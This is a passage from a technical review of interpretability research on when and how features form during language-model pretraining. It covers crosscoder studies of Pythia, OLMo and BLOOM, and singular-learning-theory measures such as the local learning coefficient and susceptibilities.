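- For questions about the output vocabulary alone, a crosscoder on the unembedding matrix needs only the saved weights.

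A crosscoder keeps its features aligned across checkpoints, but its dictionary may still depend on the seed. Bayazit and colleagues found that crosscoders trained with three different seeds all reconstructed activations well, but this doesn't guarantee that they learned the same features. An important claim about when a feature formed is worth checking by training a second dictionary with a new seed and seeing whether the feature appears again with a similar history.

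## When directions form in language-model pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Three studies used the matching methods described above to study when features form during this stage. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on two Pythia models, Bayazit and colleagues trained them on three model families, and Xu and colleagues applied SAE-Track to Pythia and GPT-2. In all three studies, features for particular words tended to form before more abstract ones, but it is less clear how suddenly the abstract ones form.

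### Initial and emergent features

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their largest crosscoders had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. They plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features from each of these crosscoders over the 32 checkpoints, and most of the curves had one of two shapes.

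Some features are already present in the randomly initialized network. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly decay. Most other features start to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and peak at various later points. Ge and colleagues call these emergent features. Some reach their peak abruptly and others gradually, and some appear only late in training.

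Most emergent features persist, with norms above a threshold of 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints, or at least 20 of the 32. Only 21 checkpoints come at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 must stay above the threshold almost to the end to reach 20 checkpoints, and one that forms at step 3,000 or later can't reach 20. Most emergent features must therefore have passed the threshold by about step 2,000.

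Emergent features also seem to change direction drastically at step 1,000, which Ge and colleagues call a universal turning point. On average, a feature's direction before that step is nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards. It then rotates more slowly, and its final direction still clearly resembles the one it had just after step 1,000. But emergent features have very small norms before step 1,000, so their early directions may be mostly noise, and the apparent change at that step may only reflect that the features had not yet formed. Features present from initialisation would be a better test, because they exist both before and after step 1,000.

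When features form also depends on the layer. Ge and colleagues trained smaller crosscoders on all 12 layers of the 160-million-parameter model. Most of the middle layers had the same two kinds of curve, but in the first two layers most features existed from initialisation.

### Simpler features tend to come first

In the larger model, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three kinds of feature:

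- A previous-token feature responds to whatever follows a particular token. In its 20 most activating passages, the preceding token is usually the same, while the token on which the feature is active varies.
- An induction feature is active on the second A in a sequence such as A B … A B, but not on the first.
- A context-sensitive feature is active on many tokens within one specific kind of text and seldom elsewhere.

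Previous-token features appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction and context-sensitive features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because an induction head needs information about previous tokens from an earlier layer.

The late date for induction features is surprising, however, because Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in a window that corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. The gap may arise because a crosscoder can split one concept into several features over time, as it did with the three repeated-text features in the smaller model. At every checkpoint after step 2,000, that model had almost exactly one such feature, but which one it was kept changing. An induction feature that appears at step 30,000 may likewise have replaced an earlier feature for the same concept.

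To test the link between timing and complexity more broadly, Ge and colleagues sampled 100 emergent features from the smaller model. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate each feature's complexity from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts), based on the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly. Features rated more complex tended to peak later in training, with a correlation of 0.309 between rating and peak step (p = 0.002).

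A correlation of 0.309 means a linear relationship with timing accounts for about 10% of the variation in complexity. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. The tendency is probably real, but a feature's complexity is a poor guide to when it will peak. A feature can also peak long after it forms, for example by forming at step 1,000 and growing until the end of training.

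### Features that take over from one another

Ge and colleagues also examined which features the smaller model uses to make a verb agree with its subject in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They computed attribution scores on 1,000 such examples and looked at the features with the highest average score across checkpoints.

The first important features to emerge respond to plural nouns, and one responds specifically to plural subjects. The next feature marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". Two later features respond to the end of such a phrase, where the verb is expected, one more accurately than the other. The phrase feature and the two end-of-phrase features are each the largest contributor at different points in training.

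This resembles what Wilam found for neurons in OpenCoder, where the model kept handling Python's grammar while the neurons it depended on for this changed. But the two end-of-phrase features could also be one concept that the crosscoder split into an earlier and a later feature. Because the ranking averages over checkpoints, it also favours features that matter for a long time and could miss one that was essential only briefly.

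### Word statistics first, features second

The loss falls fastest at the start of training, before most features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the first, statistical learning, the model learns how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. In the second, feature learning, it reduces the loss further by forming sparse features in superposition.

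In a language with two words, where one makes up 80% of the text and the other 20%, an untrained model that gives each word a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats. Learning only the two frequencies lowers the loss to 0.50 nats, which is the entropy of the word distribution and the lowest loss possible without using context.

Ge and colleagues measured how far the model was from the true frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

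> D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the model's probability for word x and Q(x) is its true frequency. In the example, D falls from 0.22 to 0. They computed it for single tokens and for pairs, using 10 million tokens of text. Both divergences fell quickly to low values early in training. Over the same period, the loss approached the lowest values possible for a model that knows only these frequencies.

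A model can plausibly learn word pairs without forming new directions. Predicting the next word from the current one alone requires only the current word's identity, which a randomly initialized network already preserves. Training then mainly has to adjust how the network turns that information into a prediction.

Subject-verb agreement results from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fit this account. Bayazit and colleagues found that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals, as in "The octopi have", by about 1 billion tokens (step 512). The noun comes directly before the verb in these cases, so word pairs can be enough to predict the verb form. The model learned agreement across a distracting clause only by about 4 billion tokens (step 2,000). In those sentences, the last word before the verb can be misleading.

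### Feature dimensionality

Ge and colleagues' other evidence for two phases is a measure of how much room features have. The dimensionality of feature i at one checkpoint is

> D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (u_i · d_j)²

where d_i is the feature's decoder direction, u_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features of equal length that point the same way have 0.5 each, because they share one dimension.

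The three features for German text, plural nouns and dates from the first section, spread 120 degrees apart in a plane, each have

> D = 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67

The total is 2, which equals the number of dimensions, so the features make full use of the space. If all three pointed almost the same way, the total would be close to 1.

In both Pythia models, the total dimensionality of the features first fell and then rose around the turning point. In the smaller model, it ended at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. The share was lower in the larger model, probably because its dictionary was too small, with 8 features per dimension compared with 128 for the smaller model. Ge and colleagues conclude that training first compresses the initial features to make room for the emergent ones, which then spread out.

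The total can also fall without any direction moving. If the feature for dates in the example shrinks to a tenth of its length, the total drops from 2 to 1.6, even though the three angles stay the same. The lengths of the initial features change a lot early in training, so part of the fall could come from changes in length. Recomputing the total with every clearly present feature scaled to the same length would separate the two effects.

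### Agreement features in three model families

In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, so Bayazit and colleagues took three of the four Pythia checkpoints they studied from this period. They also studied OLMo and BLOOM. For each model, they trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer, using groups of three checkpoints. As a check, they also trained crosscoders on pairs of checkpoints.

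For each checkpoint, annotators described the ten features that most helped the model choose the right verb. They didn't know when each feature mattered, so their expectations about early and late features could not easily affect the descriptions. The table gives some of the results. The three numbers for each feature are its relative indirect effects (RelIE), the shares of its total effect at each checkpoint.

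| Model and checkpoints (tokens) | What the feature responds to | RelIE | Role in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: 1, 4 and 286 billion | Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45, 0.41, 0.14 | Fades |
| Pythia | Regular plural nouns | 0.00, 0.99, 0.01 | Matters only in the middle |
| Pythia | Prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Emerges late |
| OLMo: 4, 33 and 3,048 billion | Nouns with endings such as "-ance" and "-ion" | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | Dropped |
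| OLMo | Plural nouns after words such as "most" | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | Persists |
| OLMo | Plural nouns for people, such as jobs | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 | Emerges by 33 billion and persists |
| BLOOM: 6, 55 and 341 billion | Main verbs in English | 0.78, 0.14, 0.07 | Fades |
| BLOOM | Relative pronouns in five languages | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 | Persists |
| BLOOM | Names in six languages | 0.05, 0.31, 0.64 | Grows |

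Bayazit and colleagues conclude that Pythia and OLMo move from detecting particular words and word endings to detecting more general grammatical categories, and that BLOOM merges features for single languages into features shared across languages. Features kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Many of Pythia's 100 most important features mattered mainly at one of two points in training, 4 billion or 286 billion tokens, although the model performed about equally well at both.

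The individual features don't all follow this order. Features for line breaks are very simple, but several mattered mainly at the last checkpoint in both Pythia and OLMo. A feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered mainly at the end in Pythia, while the similar feature in OLMo mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints. In BLOOM, a feature for plural nouns in six languages had most of its effect at 6 billion tokens and almost none by the end. The move towards abstraction is therefore a tendency among the features that matter for agreement, with exceptions in every model.

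BLOOM's languages also came to share more features, though to different degrees. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important agreement features for each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared less with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the two languages' more complex agreement systems limit the overlap.

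"Dropped" in the table means only that a feature stopped mattering for agreement. A feature for plural nouns, for example, may still help with other predictions. The crosscoders may also have missed more of the features that the model used late in training. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens but by 0.54 nats at 286 billion.

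### Gradual formation and continued drift

Xu and colleagues divide features into two types. A token-level feature is active mainly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature is active on tokens with related meanings, such as "authentication" and the programming expression "getRole()". Their main results come from an early layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

They followed 256 random features by reading the passages that activated each one most strongly, and found three patterns:

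- Some token-level features kept responding to the same token throughout.
- Some features shifted from one token to another, or from a token to a broader concept.
- Some features began as noise and gradually came to respond to one token or concept.

The progress measure compares how similar the network's activations are on a feature's top 25 tokens with how similar they are on random tokens. Token-level features generally scored high from the start, while concept-level features started lower, rose and then levelled off. Features for several forms of one word, such as "utilize" and "utilizing", often scored in between. Most scores changed smoothly over training, so Xu and colleagues conclude that features mostly form gradually.

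Token-level features can score high early in training because even the random networks that Heap and colleagues tested keep each word recognizable. A high score at step 0 therefore shows only that the network can tell words apart.

Xu and colleagues also compared each feature's direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The similarity was often low at first, rose quickly, and levelled off late in training. Many directions kept moving after the features' meanings had stabilized. A feature can keep responding to the same tokens and having the same effect while its direction rotates, if the later layers adjust. A direction for German found at step 20,000 may therefore steer the model only weakly at step 100,000, even though the model still has a German feature.

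### Step 1,000 and the learning-rate warm-up

The turning point at step 1,000 falls within Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, while the weight updates are still growing. The warm-up lasts about 1% of the run, or roughly 1,430 of 143,000 steps. If the learning rate rises linearly, it reaches 36% of its maximum by step 512 and 70% by step 1,000. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warm-up mainly moves the network towards regions where the loss surface is less sharply curved, so that it can train at a high learning rate.

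Steps are therefore an uneven measure of progress in this period. If we add up the learning rates, the first 1,000 steps equal about 350 steps at the full rate, and the next 1,000 equal about 935. The weights could move much further in the second interval, which is also when many emergent features grow. A process that advanced steadily as the weights moved would seem to speed up around then when measured in steps.

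*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how models that fill in missing words learn syntax, shows how to check for this. The transition in that study came well after a warm-up of 10,000 steps, and it remained abrupt when the researchers plotted it against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, or the length of the path they had travelled, instead of the number of steps. Pythia's weights are public, so researchers could plot the decoder norms against the weights' size and distance from the starting point, and estimate the path length from the saved checkpoints.

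*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists a maximum learning rate of 0.0006 for the smaller of the two models that Ge and colleagues studied and 0.00012 for the larger. Despite this fivefold difference, the turning point came at about the same step in both, so the absolute size of the learning rate probably doesn't determine when it occurs. But the models also share a warm-up schedule and processed the same text in the same order, and either could explain the similar timing. Retraining a small Pythia model twice, with warm-ups of, say, 500 and 5,000 steps, would show whether the turning point moves with the warm-up.

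If a longer warm-up delays when features begin to form, the two-phase account could still be right, because both phases might happen later in the same order. But a delay would weaken the claim that features begin at a particular number of steps or tokens because of properties of language or the architecture.

### How spacing and thresholds affect suddenness

Pythia has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, at step 1,000, so we can't always tell how quickly a feature formed in that interval. Suppose the norm of one feature grows from 0 at step 600 to 1 at step 1,900, the norm of another grows from 0 at step 938 to 1 at step 1,138, and both grow steadily. The first takes 1,300 steps to form and the second takes 200, but both have norms of 0, 0.31 and 1 at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

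The crosscoder can also make a gradual start look abrupt, because its sparsity penalty removes weak contributions. With the simple L1 penalty from the previous section and λ = 0.4, true contributions of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at successive checkpoints become 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The feature doubles in strength at each checkpoint, but it seems absent at the first three and then appears suddenly. Ge and colleagues' modified penalty and threshold also suppress weak features, though the size of the effect would differ.

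Two measures of the same network can also differ in whether they show a jump. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) followed the internal dynamics of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia through 19 checkpoints. The inertia coefficient jumped to near zero as the model entered what the paper calls the working phase. The contraction rate turned positive without such a jump, but it had to be estimated from several neighbouring checkpoints together, which can smooth out a jump.

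Ge and colleagues' turning point is easier to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' smooth curves because the two groups measured different things. Ge and colleagues measured when a feature's decoder norm rises from near zero, while Xu and colleagues measured how similar the activations become on tokens chosen at the end of training. The activations can grow more alike for a long time before and after the decoder norm rises.

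Denser checkpoints would help more than a better threshold. The Stanford GPT-2 models that Xu and colleagues used have a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000. A crosscoder trained on 20 of these checkpoints could distinguish a feature that forms in 200 steps from one that takes 1,300.

### Beyond one layer of Pythia

Ge and colleagues' most detailed results come from one layer of one small model, and it is unclear how far the patterns extend beyond Pythia. The larger model helps test whether the patterns depend on model size, but it provides little evidence about the effects of training data or schedule. Results from the small model's other layers suggest that both kinds of curve are common in the middle of the network and that their proportions change with depth.

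The other two studies support the general order more strongly than the date. Xu and colleagues found gradual formation and late drift in three sizes of Pythia, in several layers of one of them, and in two sizes of GPT-2 trained on different text. One of the GPT-2 models was an exception early in training, when all its activations became nearly alike. Bayazit and colleagues found a shift towards more general features in OLMo and BLOOM, but only among features relevant to agreement. Their first OLMo checkpoint after initialisation was at 2 billion tokens, the point where the turn occurs in Pythia, so their results don't establish whether OLMo has a similar turn or when it begins.

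During training, the predictions of language models with quite different architectures change in similar ways. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared transformers with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences. This makes it more likely that Ge and colleagues' first phase is general, but it is weaker evidence for the second, because models can make similar predictions with different internal features.

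## Finding stages of development from the loss surface

The methods described so far start with a choice of what to measure, such as a neuron, a direction or a dictionary of features. Singular learning theory lets researchers look for stages of development without choosing any of these first. They measure how freely the weights around a checkpoint can vary without raising the loss much, repeat this over training, and look for periods in which the measurement changes. They then investigate what the network learned in each period.

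### How much freedom the weights have

Many weight settings give a network almost the same loss. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and uses only their sum. Raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 doesn't change the loss, so the best settings form a line instead of a single point. Researchers call a loss surface with this kind of freedom degenerate. If the network later starts using u and v separately, the freedom disappears. This method of finding stages relies on the idea that forming new structure changes how much freedom the weights have.

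The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom by volume. Take all the weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's own. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

> ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula has an extra factor that changes more slowly.) If the loss depends on a single weight as w², the settings within ε lie between −√ε and √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes this range 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range becomes only 3.2 times smaller and λ is 1/4. An unused weight keeps its whole range and contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms, the contributions add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has an LLC of 3/4. The loss (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2, although it involves two weights.

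A lower LLC means the weights have more freedom and, in this sense, the model is simpler. Each time we halve the error we accept, the number of bits needed to specify the weights grows by about the LLC. Steepness doesn't affect the LLC. For example, w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2.

The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of training a single network. With n examples, the most probable region of weights is approximately the one with the lowest value of

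> n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. The simple solution has the lower total with 10,000 examples (5,092 against 5,176), but the complex one has the lower total with 30,000 (15,009 against 15,103). The switch happens at about 20,000 examples. It is sharp because even the difference of 94 at 30,000 examples makes the region around the complex solution e⁹⁴ times as probable as the region around the simple one.

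Networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, treat the Bayesian result as an analogy that motivates looking for stages. They cite work by Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, in which both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched abruptly between solutions and the estimated LLC changed at the same time.

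### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that needs only the average loss of nearby weight settings:

> λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here w* is the checkpoint's weights, L is the loss on a sample of data, and E is an average over weight settings drawn from around w*. The probability of drawing a setting w is proportional to

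> exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

so the draws favour a low loss, to a degree set by nβ, and stay close to the checkpoint, to a degree set by γ. The usual way to obtain them is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data and move slightly downhill.
3. Move slightly back towards the checkpoint.
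4. Add a little random noise to every weight.
5. Record the loss and return to step 2.

We can check the estimator on a single weight with loss w². With nβ = 30 and no pull towards the checkpoint, the draws follow a bell curve with a variance of 1/60. The average rise in loss is therefore 1/60, and multiplying by 30 gives 1/2, the correct LLC. If the loss is 100w², the draws cover a narrower range, but the average rise is still 1/60.

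The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one, so the sampler may drift away to a point with lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by making the pull towards the checkpoint strong enough.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs on part of the Pile. They estimated the LLC throughout training, using 20 chains of 200 sampling steps at each checkpoint. They divided the run into five stages by placing a boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off, then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and structure during each stage.

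| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | Which tokens tend to follow which |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | To use the positions of tokens, and to predict common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads, the first part of the induction circuit |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, and with them in-context learning |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

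The first boundary has the closest match, since near step 900 the model's predictions were closest to those based only on the current token. This order also fits the two phases Ge and colleagues proposed for Pythia, in which word statistics come first and more complex features later.

Other boundaries are harder to interpret. The heads that later made up the induction circuit had already begun to work together in stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably, so the circuit took three stages to form. The LLC fell during stage 3, so by this measure the model became simpler while previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues have no full theoretical explanation for such falls.

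A second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, receives pairs of inputs and outputs and has to infer the linear rule that connects them. Late in training, its LLC fell sharply while many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. When such a weight is zero, changes to other weights that act through it no longer affect the output, which plausibly explains part of the fall in the LLC.

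Each stage lasts thousands of steps, so some measure of structure is likely to change during it, and the researchers chose their measures after seeing the boundaries. Runs from other random starting points had similar boundaries, so the boundaries are less likely to be noise. A stronger test would be to choose the measures first, then use the LLC of a new run to predict when each measure will change.

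### One head and one kind of data

A single number for the whole model can't show where a change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the same small language model but restricted the measurement in two ways. To study one attention head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. To study one kind of data, such as computer code, they calculated the loss on that data instead of on the usual training mixture.

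The curves for different heads started out similar and then diverged. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched types of head, such as induction heads and previous-token heads, that the researchers had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads with a high LLC had memorised many common combinations of tokens, while heads with a low LLC followed short rules, such as continuing a repetition or closing a bracket.

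At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on the ordinary data mixture, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. This suggested that the head specialised in repetitions common in code. Ablation supported this, because switching that head off most harmed the model's predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. Ablation does not show whether code in the training data caused the specialisation, but training the model without code could test that.

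Wang and colleagues also measured the LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler token combinations. From stage 3 onwards, the LLC of several first-layer heads on this text fell, although ablation suggested that these heads still handled token combinations. They guessed that the heads were shifting from simple combinations to supporting second-layer heads with complex ones. Interventions on the connections between heads supported this. A second-layer head that closes brackets came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets at about the predicted time. One first-layer head handled a different set of combinations at step 8,500 and bracket patterns by the end of training, so heads can change roles during training much as neurons do.

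Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values. If one head's estimate is higher than another's, they expect its true LLC to be higher too.

### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities measure how one component of a model responds to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, consider a training distribution q with a small share h of some other distribution q′ mixed in:

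> q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

They describe the component by a quantity φ, which is how much the overall loss rises when only the component's weights move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero:

> χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The angle brackets mean an average over the weight settings around the checkpoint, and ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Adding some of q′ makes weight settings with a high loss on q′ less probable. If these settings tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. The covariance measures this tendency, so researchers can estimate the response from weight settings sampled around the original checkpoint, without retraining on the new mixture.

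The same calculation works for a single token in its context. In the earlier example, "Ivarsson" should follow the second "Captain". Suppose four draws for an attention head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while the loss on "Ivarsson" minus the average loss is 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The covariance is 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025. The changes that damage the head also make "Ivarsson" harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the susceptibility is positive, the head tends to make the token harder to predict, which they call "suppression".

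They computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the same 3-million-parameter model on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, to each layer separately. The largest pattern was common to all heads and separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others, and did so in four independently trained models. A third pattern partly matched the heads that close brackets.

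The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. It recurred in all four models, so it is unlikely to be noise, but the researchers already knew which heads to expect. A pattern this small would be harder to recognise in a model whose circuits are unknown. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the effect of ablating a head on the same token. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation can't easily confirm an individual value.

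### Token patterns over training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) computes susceptibilities for this model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The paper plots the tokens at each checkpoint using UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together.

At step 900, tokens of different kinds were mostly mixed in the plot. By step 17,500, word endings, numbers, brackets and repeated sequences occupied different parts of it. The average susceptibility of repeated sequences rose slowly from about step 2,000 and rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variation among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding that the induction circuit was mostly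 in place by the end of stage 4.

The plots also revealed a pattern nobody had been looking for. By step 9,000, a group of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces had separated from the other tokens. At the end of training, tokens further out in this group had, on average, more spaces before them. The researchers infer that the model learned to distinguish spaces by how many came before, perhaps using many heads, but they don't know the mechanism. Their tokenizer often gives each space its own token, which probably makes the pattern more prominent than it would be in other models. The same overall layout appeared in all four training runs, even though the heads responsible differed between runs.

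UMAP can distort distances, so the overall shape of these plots is weaker evidence than the average susceptibilities. Up to a constant, a head's susceptibility to a token approximates how fast the head's restricted LLC would change if that token became slightly more common in the data. Replacing the head's φ with the loss on a test example turns the susceptibility into a Bayesian influence function, which traces a prediction to individual training examples.

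### Estimates depend on the sampler

The main technical objection is that the estimates depend on the settings of the sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only these settings for one trained model, and the estimated LLC changed systematically with γ. A single weight shows why. If c is nβ times the curvature of the loss, the weight contributes

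> ½ × c / (c + γ)

to the estimate, whereas the true contribution is 1/2. With c = 100, the estimate is 0.45 for γ = 10 and 0.125 for γ = 300.

Keeping the settings constant makes checkpoints easier to compare, but part of a change in the estimated LLC may still come from a change in steepness, which doesn't affect the true LLC. For example, with γ fixed at 100, a rise in c from 100 to 900 raises the weight's contribution to the estimate from 0.25 to 0.45, although its true LLC stays at 1/2.

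Researchers choose sampler settings in several ways. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) looks for a range in which the estimate no longer depends on the step size. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers, partly on deep linear networks, whose true LLC can be calculated. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight gave more consistent curves for attention heads. It failed visibly when its steps were too large, whereas ordinary SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss jumps, keeps drifting or levels off at different values in different chains, but it lists the robustness of this selection as an open question.

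### Larger models

Small models make it easy to check results against known circuits, but these studies don't show whether the methods work at larger scales. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters across training checkpoints. As an independent check, it also measured how far the precision of the weights could be reduced before the loss rose by a set amount. The LLC was linearly related to this measure of compressibility over much of training. The estimates therefore contain information about a large model's complexity, but this doesn't show that their plateaus separate meaningful stages.

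In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities in the 14-million-parameter Pythia. They found 510 interpretable groups, such as words that begin sentences, brackets after a function name, and "thus" and "therefore". Half the groups matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These results concern finished models, so they don't show when the model began to treat the tokens in a group alike.

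Cost limits how many checkpoints researchers can study. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to compute susceptibilities for all the attention heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at one checkpoint. At that price, analyzing all 154 published checkpoints would cost about $770,000, though a few well-spaced ones may be enough.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the most direct test on a larger model in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the 1-billion-parameter Pythia closes brackets, using all 154 checkpoints. They first identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs as the circuit for this task, using ablations and other interventions without any loss geometry. Then they tested whether measures of the loss surface pick out the same components at the same times.

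With its standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, so it sampled models whose predictions differed from the checkpoint's. Pulling the weights toward the checkpoint strongly enough to prevent this produced estimates that reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore used much smaller random changes and checked that the predictions stayed nearly the same.

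Their simplest measure was the average curvature of the loss for each component. Changes in this curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's ablation effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median effect across all components. The curvature therefore mostly reflects a trend shared by the whole model, so it is a poor guide to when a particular component takes on its role.

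A second measure, closer to the LLC, counts the independent directions in a component's weights that the data constrain. It was more specific to each component. Its changes tracked changes in ablation effects for components outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grew in importance by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained. This growth corresponds to the change from w² to 100w², which the LLC ignores. The LLC would probably also miss growth like that of Quirke and colleagues' German neuron, whose influence kept increasing long after its meaning was clear.

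Ji and colleagues also followed a direction that encodes the distance back to the most recent open bracket. A linear probe explained 3% of the variation in this distance at the start of training and 68% at the end. The standard SGLD estimate tracked this development moderately well (0.46), but none of the local measures did. The standard estimate was also the one whose draws changed the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues think it reflected a trend common to the whole model, so the match may be a coincidence of timing.

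At the final checkpoint, the rankings of components by an LLC estimate and by ablation had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but 0.16 on natural text with brackets. The researchers had identified the circuit only on artificial strings, and the model may also use other components on natural text.

### From a stage to a direction

Even a well-established stage boundary doesn't identify which neuron or direction formed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC curve. Restricting the LLC to one head narrows the search, but a head can write many directions to the residual stream. The 3-million-parameter model has no MLP neurons, so its stages can't show when MLP neurons acquire their meanings.

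The restricted LLC works for any chosen set of weights, so researchers could in principle apply it to the input and output weights of a single MLP neuron. Susceptibilities for the same weights would show which tokens the neuron helps to predict at each checkpoint. Neuron 669 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia would be a good first case, because researchers already know its history from other methods.

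Comparing LLC plateaus with crosscoder results would test whether the plateaus mark real changes in structure. Using crosscoders, Ge and colleagues found that most features in two Pythia models began to form around step 1,000. If the plateaus do mark such changes, one should appear near that step in the same models, and a change in the learning-rate warm-up that shifts when the features form should also shift the plateau.

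## Why a neuron comes to respond to several things

Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, and researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first is superposition, in which the network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. The second is accident, in which random starting weights make a neuron respond slightly to two features and training strengthens both responses. The third is recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and later comes to respond to related things as well. The trained neuron can look the same in all three cases, but its responses should develop differently during training.

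### Superposition in a toy model

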